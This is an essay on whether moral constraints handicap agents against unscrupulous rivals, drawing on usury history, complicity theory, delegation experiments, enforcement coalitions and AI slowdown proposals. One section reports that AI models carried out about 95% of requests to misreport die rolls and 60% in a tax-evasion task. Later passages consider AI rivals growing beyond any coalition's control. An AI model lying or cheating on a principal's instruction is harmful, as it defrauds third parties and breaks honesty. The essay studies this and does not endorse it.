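The medieval Church treated lending money at interest, or usury, as a sin. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council denied notorious usurers communion and Christian burial. But farmers needed money before the harvest and kings needed it for wars, so many Christians who would not lend at interest still borrowed at interest.

Some of the lenders were Jews. Jewish law forbade Jews to charge each other interest but, on the usual reading of Deuteronomy, let them charge outsiders, so a Jew who lent to Christians at interest broke no rule of his own. Many towns also kept Jews out of other trades, and rulers wanted lenders they could tax. But many Jews never lent money, and Christians, including the great Italian banking houses, lent on a large scale, often through contracts that disguised the interest. The familiar picture of Jews as the moneylenders of medieval Europe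 is therefore misleading.

In England the Crown took much of the profit. It taxed Jewish lenders heavily and could seize their estates when they died, but the lenders got the blame. In 1190, men who owed them money helped lead a mob in York that drove about 150 Jews to their deaths, and the rioters then burned the records of the debts. Edward I forbade Jews to lend at interest in 1275 and expelled them in 1290. Doing what others will not do can therefore be profitable without enriching those who do it, if someone more powerful can take the profit.

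In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas thought a Christian could borrow for a good purpose from someone already willing to charge interest, but could not induce anyone to lend at interest. This distinction is hard to apply because steady demand from borrowers makes people willing to lend at interest.

### Richer, but further behind

Suppose a constrained firm and a rival each sell one unit of a product a year for 150. Making a unit costs 100 the clean way and 60 the forbidden way, so the constrained firm has a handicap of 40. If the rival is the only firm it can buy from, and charges 90 to make its unit, the handicap falls to 30. The rival earns 30 on the deal, in addition to the 90 it makes from its own unit.

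| How the constrained firm gets its unit | Its profit | Rival's profit | Its share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes it cleanly for 100 | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Buys it from the rival for 90 | 60 | 120 | 33% |
| Buys it from the rival for 80 | 70 | 110 | 39% |
| Buys it for 60 from competing sellers | 90 | 90 | 50% |

At a price of 90, the constrained firm earns more but falls further behind. The deal saves 40 in total, and the firm gets only 10 of that, or a quarter, which is less than the 36 percent of profits it already had. Its share rises only if the price is below about 86. However, any price below 100 helps it against a third firm that uses the forbidden method and sells to nobody. A constrained firm with many rivals may therefore benefit from buying from one of them to keep up with the rest.

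If sellers compete, the price falls to 60, they earn nothing on the trade and the handicap disappears. But if there is only one seller and the constrained firm closes its clean factory because buying is cheaper, the firm can no longer fall back on making the unit for 100, and the seller can charge almost 150. A seller that cares more about market share than profit might then stop selling to the firm.

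Some advantages are also hard to buy. A state can buy ore from a mine its neighbour conquered, but the neighbour keeps the territory and the army. Similarly, if a company rents servile minds it would not create, their maker keeps the knowledge of how to make more.

### Is the buyer an accomplice?

Few people think that someone who hires a killer has kept a rule against murder. Lepora and Goodin examine less obvious cases in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Their short summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must be at least potentially causal. People who carry out a wrong together are more than accomplices, and each is fully responsible.

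*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their formula for an accomplice's blame:

blame = *R* × *B* × *C* + *R* × *S*,

where *R* is how responsible the accomplice is, which depends on acting freely and knowingly, *B* is how bad the wrong is, *C* is the size of the contribution, and *S* is how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1. A firm that freely and knowingly buys from a brutal mine (*R* = 1, *B* = 0.9), accounts for a tenth of its trade (*C* = 0.1) and wishes the miners well (*S* = 0) has a blame of 0.09. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has none, because *R* is zero.

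So a buyer with good intentions is still to blame, but only slightly if its contribution is small. Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity can be the right choice when it is the only way to achieve some greater good, as when an aid agency can feed starving people only by supplying a warlord. An agent that reasons this way about its purchases is reluctant rather than constrained, even if it would never commit the wrong itself.

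The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people can be accountable even when their actions make no difference. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes his example of the 1945 firebombing of Dresden, in which about 8,000 airmen flew 1,000 planes. Just as many civilians would have died if 999 had flown, so every crew could say it changed nothing. Kutz holds them accountable because they intentionally took part in what the group did. His principle clearly covers a firm that invests in the mine, but less clearly covers a customer, who may have no part in any plan the miners' employer would recognize.

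Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that accomplices must make a difference, and that they make it through the principal wrongdoer. On this view, a customer is an accomplice if their order leads the mine to dig more ore, but not if it changes nothing. Gardner allows that profiting afterwards may be a separate wrong, as when companies take advantage of cheap infrastructure that slaves built.

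### "Someone else would have done it"

When Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point", arguing that the police could have bought it from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument. People had earlier used it to defend arms sales to apartheid South Africa.

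Christensen points out that the claim may be false. An extra arms seller can push prices down, so an oppressive government buys more weapons. Officials may also make the claim without looking at the evidence, in which case they have acted badly even if it is true.

The claim is sometimes true and still seems no excuse. Christensen discusses a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a traveller, Jim, some jellybeans to do it instead. Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to accept, even though the villager would be no worse off. Christensen notes that Jim has to kill the villager to earn the jellybeans, while many arms dealers have what they want once the buyer has paid, even if nobody ever fires the weapons.

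The defense that the goods would have been made anyway is strongest when a constrained buyer saves least by buying them. If competing sellers can make any number of units at 60, each unit the buyer orders is one more unit made the forbidden way, and the defense is false. It can be true if supply is fixed, for example because a conquered mine yields the same amount of ore every year and somebody else would take whatever the buyer left. But if those other customers would otherwise pay 100 for clean ore, they will bid the price up to nearly 100, and the buyer will save almost nothing.

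People don't always accept the excuse that someone else will do it if they don't. In an experiment reported in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), participants acted more selfishly when someone else would take the deal if they refused it, but only where no social norm marked the selfish act as immoral.

### Does the constraint still protect anyone?

Suppose the forbidden method injures one worker per unit, and 100 scrupulous firms need a unit each. If they make their own cleanly, nobody is injured. If they all buy from an unscrupulous supplier, 100 workers are injured, as many as if the firms had no scruples. A high price might persuade a few firms to buy fewer units, which would prevent some injuries, but at a price of 60 they no longer have that reason to cut back. Any profit the supplier makes also helps it grow.

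When an agent leaves forbidden acts to others, its partners keep somewhat more protection than workers do. Nobody else can break the agent's promises for it, so a rule against promise-breaking still protects partners who rely on its word. But the agent can hire someone to mislead them about other things, and those who find out will have little reason to pay extra for its honesty.

A wider rule, which also forbids buying from offenders, protects victims better but restores the full handicap of 40. It also adds the expense of checking suppliers, many of whom will say they use the clean method. Good instructions may not be enough either. In an experiment by Szymczak (2026), principals hired agents whose decisions affected a third party, and set them targets that respected ethical limits. On average, the agents still took money from the third party. The contracts were unenforceable, although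 their terms did influence the agents' decisions.

### Who gets the blame for a delegated act?

Outsourcing would not protect the buyer's reputation if onlookers blamed the buyer as much as the seller. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with groups of four. The first player could split 20 points fairly, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving 9 each to himself and the second player and 1 each to the two receivers. He could also let the second player choose the split. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the others.

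First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. If a first player delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, the first player lost an average of 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. First players could expect 5.93 points from delegating, compared with 4.80 from choosing the fair split themselves and 4.73 from choosing the unfair one. When receivers could punish, 56 percent of first players delegated, compared with 17 percent when receivers could not.

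One variant comes close to a side constraint, though the restriction came from the rules of the game rather than from conscience. The first player could choose the fair split or delegate the decision, but could not choose the unfair split himself. About 78 percent delegated, and nearly two thirds of the second players who received the decision chose the unfair split. Receivers still punished the first player lightly, by 1.53 points, even though delegating was his only way to reach the unfair outcome. He earned 6.42 points by delegating, compared with 4.89 for being fair.

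Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that even an intermediary who could only choose between two unfair outcomes drew punishment away from the person who had put him in that position. Delegating to chance deflects less punishment. When Bartling and Fischbacher let first players delegate to a die, those whose die produced the unfair split lost 2.98 points to punishment, more than twice as much as when a person had chosen it. How much punishment someone avoids by delegating to an AI agent would therefore depend a good deal on whether onlookers see the agent as more like a person or more like a die.

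Delegation can also make people less generous without anyone giving an improper order. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less from agents, and in many cases close to nothing. The principals never had to ask for selfishness, since they could keep hiring whichever agent left them the most. The effect isn't universal. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), people chose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than agents did, perhaps because the greediest people don't trust anyone else with their money.

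### Delegating dishonesty to machines

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who delegate to AI. In the first, 597 people privately saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them.

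| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

More people asked for a lie when they could do so less explicitly. A second experiment, among people who had chosen to delegate, had much the same results. Most participants seem to have had a scruple against saying something false, but not against turning a dial that would make a machine say it. A company does the same thing when it tells an AI agent to raise profits and doesn't ask how.

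Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions for the die task asked for some cheating, whether they were for a human or an AI. Human agents carried out only 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. Four AI models carried out about 95 percent of such requests in the die task and 60 percent in a tax evasion task.

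A principal who wants a human to cheat would have to ask two and a half to four people, on average, to find one who complied. A machine that complies makes that search unnecessary, and competition between AI suppliers could push the price of a forbidden act close to the cost of supplying it. The models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the result may not hold for newer ones. Restrictions also reduced cheating to some extent, most of all when the user's own instructions told the model that it must not misreport a roll under any circumstances. General reminders about fairness did less. If developers train models to refuse, dishonesty becomes harder to buy, and part of the competitive handicap returns for people who would have bought it.

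### Paying rivals to abstain

A constrained agent can also pay an unconstrained one to give up the forbidden act. Ord calls an exchange "moral trade" when differences in moral views make it possible. In his main example, Victoria cares about animals and Paul cares about the poor. She gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, he stops eating meat in return, and both think the deal makes the world better.

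Paying a competitor in cash to stop can be ruinous. In the two-firm example, the rival saves 40 by using the forbidden method, so it might accept 45 to stop. The constrained firm's profit then falls from 50 to 5 and the rival's rises from 90 to 95, which cuts the constrained firm's share of total profit from 36 percent to 5 percent. The constrained firm can afford the payment only when the rival gains little from the act. If the forbidden method saved just 1, a payment of 2 would be enough, and the constrained firm's share would fall only from 49.5 percent to 48 percent.

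Victoria avoids this problem because her money goes to the poor and does not make Paul richer. This works only because Paul has moral aims of his own. An expansion maximizer would want payment in resources, which would increase its share. Rivals who spend money against each other can do better still. Ord imagines a supporter and an opponent of gun control who each planned to give $1,000 to their own side's campaign. They agree to give it all to Oxfam instead, so neither loses ground to the other.

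Ord notes that a rigid refusal to lie or break promises makes an agent easier to trust in such deals, but the agent still has to trust the other side. In 1817 Britain agreed to pay Spain £400,000 to end its slave trade, but slavers kept landing captives in Cuba for decades. Inspections can help, as can deposits that a party forfeits if it breaks the deal.

It is much harder to know what the other side would have done without the payment. Suppose ten firms each demand 45 to give up a forbidden method, but only four would have used it. Paying all ten costs 450, or 112.50 for each firm that changes its conduct. If twenty firms demand payment the next year and still only four would have used the method, the figure rises to 225. Contracts don't solve this, because no court can establish what would have happened otherwise. Ord thinks long agreements make the problem worse, and he expects such trades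 to work best over short periods, between friends or people of known character.

Payment can also encourage the act itself. Ord imagines a man who starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. In the 1990s the charity Christian Solidarity International bought the freedom of tens of thousands of people in Sudan. Critics, including UNICEF, warned that the money would encourage slave raids, and journalists later reported that some of those freed had posed as slaves. The charity rejected the accusations.

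Ord doubts that such incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay if they believed it made things worse. This is too optimistic when there are many payers, because each may do some good with its own payment while slightly increasing the reward for threatening everyone else, as families do when they pay ransoms. A payer can discourage new threats by compensating only those who were committing the act before anyone offered money. Parliament did roughly this in 1833, when it paid existing slave owners, but such a rule pays the worst offenders and gives nothing to those who had always refused.

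## Can a coalition bind every competitor to the same constraint?

Christiano expects strong scruples to break the strategy-stealing assumption unless a majority can agree to crush the unscrupulous. If the majority succeeds, the scruple stops being a handicap, because nobody can gain share by ignoring a rule that binds every competitor. Obeying the rule may still hurt them all, some more than others. A ban on bribery, for example, is hardest on firms with bad products.

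An enforcement coalition is a group that imposes the same constraint on its members and on outsiders. It can punish violators by refusing to trade with them instead of going to war, but only if it is large enough that losing its trade would hurt them.

### How large must the coalition be?

Suppose breaking a rule raises an agent's income by 4 percent, while losing all its trading partners would lower it by 10 percent. If the coalition accounts for a share *s* of all trade and refuses to trade with violators, a violator gains 4 percent and loses 10*s* percent. Complying is more profitable when 10*s* is greater than 4, which means the coalition must hold more than 40 percent of trade.

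With 35 percent of trade, the coalition breaks up because violators come out 0.5 percent ahead. Members leave, and each departure weakens the penalty. With 45 percent, violators end up 0.5 percent behind, so outsiders want to join. The same agents could therefore all obey the rule or all ignore it, depending on how many obeyed at the start. Founders can avoid a weak start by agreeing that the rule takes effect only after enough others have signed.

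The threshold is higher if violators can hide, or if refusing to trade also hurts the coalition. Let *g* be the gain from breaking the rule, *L* the loss from exclusion by everyone, and *q* the chance of catching a violator. Let *c* be what a coalition member would lose if it stopped trading with everyone else. A violator then expects to lose *qLs*, and a member expects to lose *qc*(1 − *s*) by shunning the violators it knows about. Compliance pays when

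*s* > (*g*/*q* + *c*)/(*L* + *c*).

| Chance of catching a violator | Shunning is free (*c* = 0) | Shunning hurts members half as much (*c* = 5) | Shunning hurts both sides equally (*c* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 50% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| 40% or less | impossible | impossible | impossible |

*Share of trade the coalition must exceed, if breaking the rule gains 4 percent and total exclusion costs 10 percent.*

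Violators can also buy through middlemen. If that halves the damage from exclusion, the 40 percent threshold rises to 80.

### Who punishes the non-punishers?

When an agent would lose a lot by shunning violators, it does best to obey the rule itself and keep trading with them. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers provide a public good that also benefits cooperators who don't punish. If everyone leaves the punishing to others, it stops.

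In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who fail to punish violators, could sustain other norms. He simulated 20 agents who could cheat to gain 3 points, at a loss of 1 point to each of the others. Any agent who saw another cheat could give up 2 points to make the cheater lose 9. Strategies that scored well became more common. Willingness to punish tended to die out, and cheating took over. When agents could also punish those who had seen cheating and done nothing, the norm against cheating could survive if conditions were favourable at the start.

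Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran Axelrod's model for longer and got the opposite result. Once almost nobody cheats, nobody notices who is unwilling to punish, so unwillingness can spread by chance until cheating returns and few people punish it. The norm collapsed quickly when they cut both the penalty for failing to punish and the punisher's own loss from imposing it to a tenth. They think this is more realistic, since people may grumble at a latecomer but rarely at colleagues who failed to complain. Raising the gain from cheating to 10 preserved the norm in almost every run, because frequent cheating exposed those who did not punish.

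*The evolution of metanorms* (Prietula and Conway, 2009) broadly confirmed Axelrod's findings, but metanorms failed between groups of unequal power unless the agents had a more elaborate system of punishment. These simulations are too sensitive to their settings to show whether real metanorms last. Galan and Izquierdo's explanation of the collapse is more useful because it suggests that a coalition is vulnerable after a long period with nobody to punish.

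In the trade model, a metanorm requires members to shun anyone who trades with violators. If the coalition has 75 percent of trade, catches every offender, and is hurt as much as violators by losing the same amount of trade, a member that keeps trading with violators saves 2.5 percent but loses 7.5 percent if the other members shun it. Such threats can work on agents who disagree with the rule. In 2018 the French oil company Total left a gas project in Iran under threat of American sanctions, although the European Union opposed them.

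Someone also has to punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd argue that this problem shrinks at each step because there are fewer failures to punish. Suppose one agent in twenty fails at each duty. A thousand agents then commit 50 violations, and if a different agent is responsible for punishing each one, only two or three of those 50 punishers fail. With so little at stake, even a weak tendency to copy the majority can keep people punishing.

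Punishers can also wait to act until there are enough of them. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models 18-person groups whose members first signal that they are willing to punish, and go ahead only if enough others signal too. Ten punishers acting together each lose a hundredth of what a lone punisher would lose, so their total loss is a tenth as large. If too few members signal, the willing members' only loss is from signaling.

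Even so, when groups form at random, a population with no punishers stays that way. The few willing to punish are usually alone in their group, so signaling that willingness puts them at a disadvantage and brings no cooperation in return. Punishment can spread when it is rare only if punishers meet each other somewhat more often than they would by chance.

A coalition may also leave punishment to its strongest member. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) found in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* that laboratory groups did this without discussion, even when the strongest member lost money by punishing. Britain played a similar role in its treaties against the slave trade. The arrangement is efficient, but it fails if the strongest member loses interest or breaks the rule itself.

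### Punishment can support any rule

*Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that if everyone punishes those who break a rule and those who fail to punish them, each person does best to follow the rule, whatever it is. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (2022) gives food taboos and female genital cutting as examples of customs that punishment can maintain. The threshold model also works the same way whether the rule is good or bad. The 4 percent could be what a firm gains by hiring from a minority that everyone else persecutes.

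*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment that produced a harmful norm. Groups of four could pay into a shared pot that returned only 80 cents for every dollar, so each contribution made the group poorer. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units a round when they could not punish each other and 3.4 when they could. In a follow-up experiment, more than half of participants rated giving nothing as socially inappropriate, although it was best for everyone.

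Participants may have carried over a habit of generosity from ordinary life, where contributing usually helps. Members of a coalition could likewise keep enforcing a rule after the reason for it has gone.

### The treaty against foreign bribery

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 could take effect only after five of the ten largest exporters involved had ratified it, and those five had to account for at least 60 percent of the ten countries' exports. Forty-six countries have now joined. Each promises to make bribing foreign officials a crime, and the members review each other's laws and enforcement in public reports.

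A government that neglects the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention risks embarrassment but doesn't lose trade. Enforcement has been uneven. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International rated only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers. Together they accounted for about 12 percent of world exports, compared with 27 percent for the countries rated active in 2018. China, the largest exporter, has never joined the convention.

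Governments are also tempted to stop enforcing a rule when doing so hurts them. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into alleged bribes by the arms maker BAE Systems in Saudi Arabia, after the Saudis threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. Criticism from other members of the convention was one reason Britain passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010.

The United States has done much of the coalition's anti-bribery enforcement, including against foreign companies that raise money in New York. The German company Siemens paid American authorities $800 million in 2008 to settle bribery charges. The American pause in enforcement in 2025 was therefore more serious than it would have been if other members had shared the work.

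Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky surveyed foreign firms in Vietnam and found that those from member countries bribed less after the reviews became stricter. They and two other researchers later found signs that firms from countries outside the convention had begun to bribe more. If so, the convention reduced bribery by its members' firms but left them with much the same handicap that American firms had faced alone since 1977.

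### Climate clubs

The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 why treaties that rely on members' self-interest tend to stay small or achieve little. In a simple example with ten identical countries, each unit of emissions that one country cuts benefits every country by 1, and cutting *a* units costs the country making the cuts *a*²/2. If each country acts alone, it cuts one unit and gets a net benefit of 9.5. If all ten cooperate, each cuts ten units and gets a net benefit of 50.

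But a country that leaves the group of ten gets 81.5, because the other nine still cut nine units each. Countries keep leaving until only three members remain, and those three get 11.5 each while outsiders get 15.5. The scruple is a handicap here even though everyone wants the treaty, because outsiders enjoy the cleaner air too.

William Nordhaus proposed climate clubs in 2015 to remove the advantage of staying out of climate agreements. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, the only coalitions that were stable without a penalty on non-members were those that cut emissions very little. With a tariff of a few percent, most regions joined when the carbon price was moderate, but far fewer did at $100 a ton.

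Unlike a refusal to trade, a tariff raises revenue, so the club may gain from punishing. In the threshold model, such a gain makes *c* negative. If *c* is −1 and the club catches everyone, it needs a third of trade instead of 40 percent. If outsiders retaliate with their own tariffs, *c* becomes positive again. Nordhaus wanted trade law to forbid such retaliation.

Barrett credits trade restrictions with helping to bring every country into the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Those restrictions covered a small group of chemicals and the products that contained them. He doubts the same approach would work as well for the climate, because almost every traded product involves emissions, and broad restrictions would hurt the countries that imposed them.

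Nobody has yet tested Nordhaus's proposal. The Climate Club that the G7 countries founded in 2022 has no penalty tariff. Since January 2026 the European Union has made importers liable for the emissions behind steel, cement and a few other goods. That removes a dirty producer's advantage in the European market but doesn't penalize the rest of its country's exports.

### Slowing AI development together

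In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on ways to slow automated AI development. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone.

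In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law, including outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). *The Next Web* reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman then proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

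If the leaders mean what they say, each would rather have a rule that binds everyone than no rule at all, so AI development is a harmful race that an agreement can end. But a company that waits while others don't could fall far behind. If rivals grow tenfold a year, as in the earlier example of a three-month pause, a 14-day wait would put them only 9 percent ahead, which may be why Anthropic can wait that long alone.

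Critics call the plan regulatory capture, meaning an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term about Amodei's November proposals, according to *Axios*. Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks the government should regulate AI but not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

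A rule can stop a harmful race and still protect the companies that are ahead. A $10 million test would cost a company with $10 billion in sales 0.1 percent of its revenue, but a company with $100 million in sales 10 percent. Mandatory testing would therefore favour large companies unless small ones were exempt. The waiting period would probably have the opposite effect, since it applies to companies whose new models are much stronger than their old ones.

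Karpf makes a more practical objection in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but bank supervisors are backed by serious government penalties. In the threshold model, good monitoring raises *q*, but if *L* is zero, complying is never the better choice.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that by early December the proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Transformer* counted three major bills on advanced AI in Congress, none yet law. Their prospects may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses.

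An American law would still leave out developers in China. Parekh notes that Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Amodei supports restricting exports of advanced chips, which resembles exclusion from trade. The restrictions slow Chinese developers whether or not they comply with any rule, so they give those developers no reason to comply unless the United States offers to lift the restrictions in return.

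### Rivals that no agreement can hold

An expansion maximizer gains nothing from an agreement to slow down, but a coalition can still deter it by threatening to exclude it from trade. Because it wants resources, it will obey a rule it never agreed to if it would gain 4 percent by breaking the rule but lose 6 percent by being excluded. This only works while it needs the coalition's trade. A small AI company has to buy chips and electricity from others, but a large one might eventually make its own. Once it would lose less than 4 percent by being excluded, even a coalition of everyone else could not deter it through trade.

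The coalition therefore has to act while such rivals are small, or stop anyone from creating them. If it waits for proof that a rival is dangerous, the rival may be self-sufficient by then. But many small rivals that look dangerous would never become so, and a coalition that acts early will punish some of them needlessly.

Other rivals are out of reach because of distance or strong defenses. Shunning would have little effect on colonists in another star system who need nothing from a coalition on Earth. If attackers need nine times the defenders' resources, the coalition may not have enough to use force either. The best time to bind colonists is before they leave, perhaps by inspecting the values of the AI systems on board.

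The coalition might also meet an alien civilization that has spent millions of years selecting for growth. Carlsmith accepts that a civilization which had limited its own competitiveness would then lose, or at least end up in a wasteful arms race. He doesn't think such a meeting is likely, because he suspects life is too rare for anyone else to be within reach.

### Enforcing a scruple by breaking it

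A coalition against conquest may have to use force against a state that has not attacked any of its members. If the constraint permits force in defense of others, the coalition can defend a victim, but it can't strike first at a state that is only growing stronger. A member that believes in a strict version of the rule has to either let that state grow or give up the principle it is enforcing.

Rules against dishonesty have the same problem, since investigators often catch liars by lying to them. In 2010 the FBI arrested 22 people in the arms and security trade for foreign bribery. Undercover operatives had offered them a fake contract to equip Gabon's presidential guard that required a payment to the country's defense minister. Two trials produced no convictions, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2012.

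A coalition that refuses to lie can still enforce its rules by auditing accounts, protecting whistleblowers and paying for information. These methods may catch fewer violators than deception would. If they catch 50 percent and deception would catch 80, a coalition that can shun violators at no cost to itself needs 80 percent of trade, instead of 50, to deter them equally.

A ban is harder to enforce without surveillance when the forbidden act takes place inside a computer. Inspectors can recognize a large data center by its buildings and power supply, but they would have to examine its software to know whether it runs servile minds. If a single home computer could run such a mind, they might have to monitor every home. Even then, as long as nobody can tell which systems are conscious, *q* could stay below 40 percent, the threshold at which enforcement becomes impossible in the example.

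An enforcement agency can itself become a threat. It needs weapons, informers and access to everyone's secrets. These are also useful for taking power, and the agency's jobs will attract people who want to use them that way. Coalition members could divide these powers among rival agencies, but the agencies would then compete, and the least scrupulous might win.

### Is the cure worse than competition?

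Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require substantial control over competition, at least to hold back expansion maximizers, and the prospect frightens him. The control might include limits on reproduction, space settlement, new technology and military power. He compares such control to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

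People who favour such control tend to picture the version they would choose, but Carlsmith warns that they may get something much worse, such as totalitarian rule or a world that stops learning and changing. A dominant coalition could behave like a guild that keeps newcomers out to protect its members' incomes. It would also have to prevent competition among its own factions for as long as the constraint was supposed to last.

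One argument for leaving competition open is that it corrects mistakes. According to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, competition between groups is what favours useful customs over harmful ones. If one coalition binds everyone to a harmful rule, no group remains outside to do better without it. This makes Boyd and Richerson's result more worrying for a world coalition than for a tribe.

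Open competition may also be less bleak than its critics fear. Carlsmith notes that agents that maximize expansion would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other. Consciousness might come with any mind that can model itself, in which case competition would not eliminate it. Such a world could contain great variety and discovery, as nature does, though Carlsmith is less hopeful that it would contain kindness to the weak.

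Whether to try to form a coalition depends on how good or bad each outcome would be and how likely the attempt is to end in tyranny. Suppose the future would be worth 100 under a good coalition, 50 under open competition and 0 under a permanent tyranny. Trying to form the coalition is then worthwhile if the risk of tyranny is below 50 percent. If the future under open competition were worth 90, the risk would have to be below 10 percent. A tyranny that tortured its subjects would be worth less than 0, which would lower the acceptable risk further. Nobody knows the value of open competition or the risk of tyranny well enough to settle the matter.

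A coalition can reduce the risk by enforcing only a few rules and leaving the rest to competition. For instance, it might ban the creation of expansion maximizers but let societies differ on how much leisure their workers get. Even a ban that narrow would be hard to define, because agents can value growth for its own sake to any degree. Competition would favour those just below the legal limit, and the coalition would repeatedly have to decide whether to lower it.
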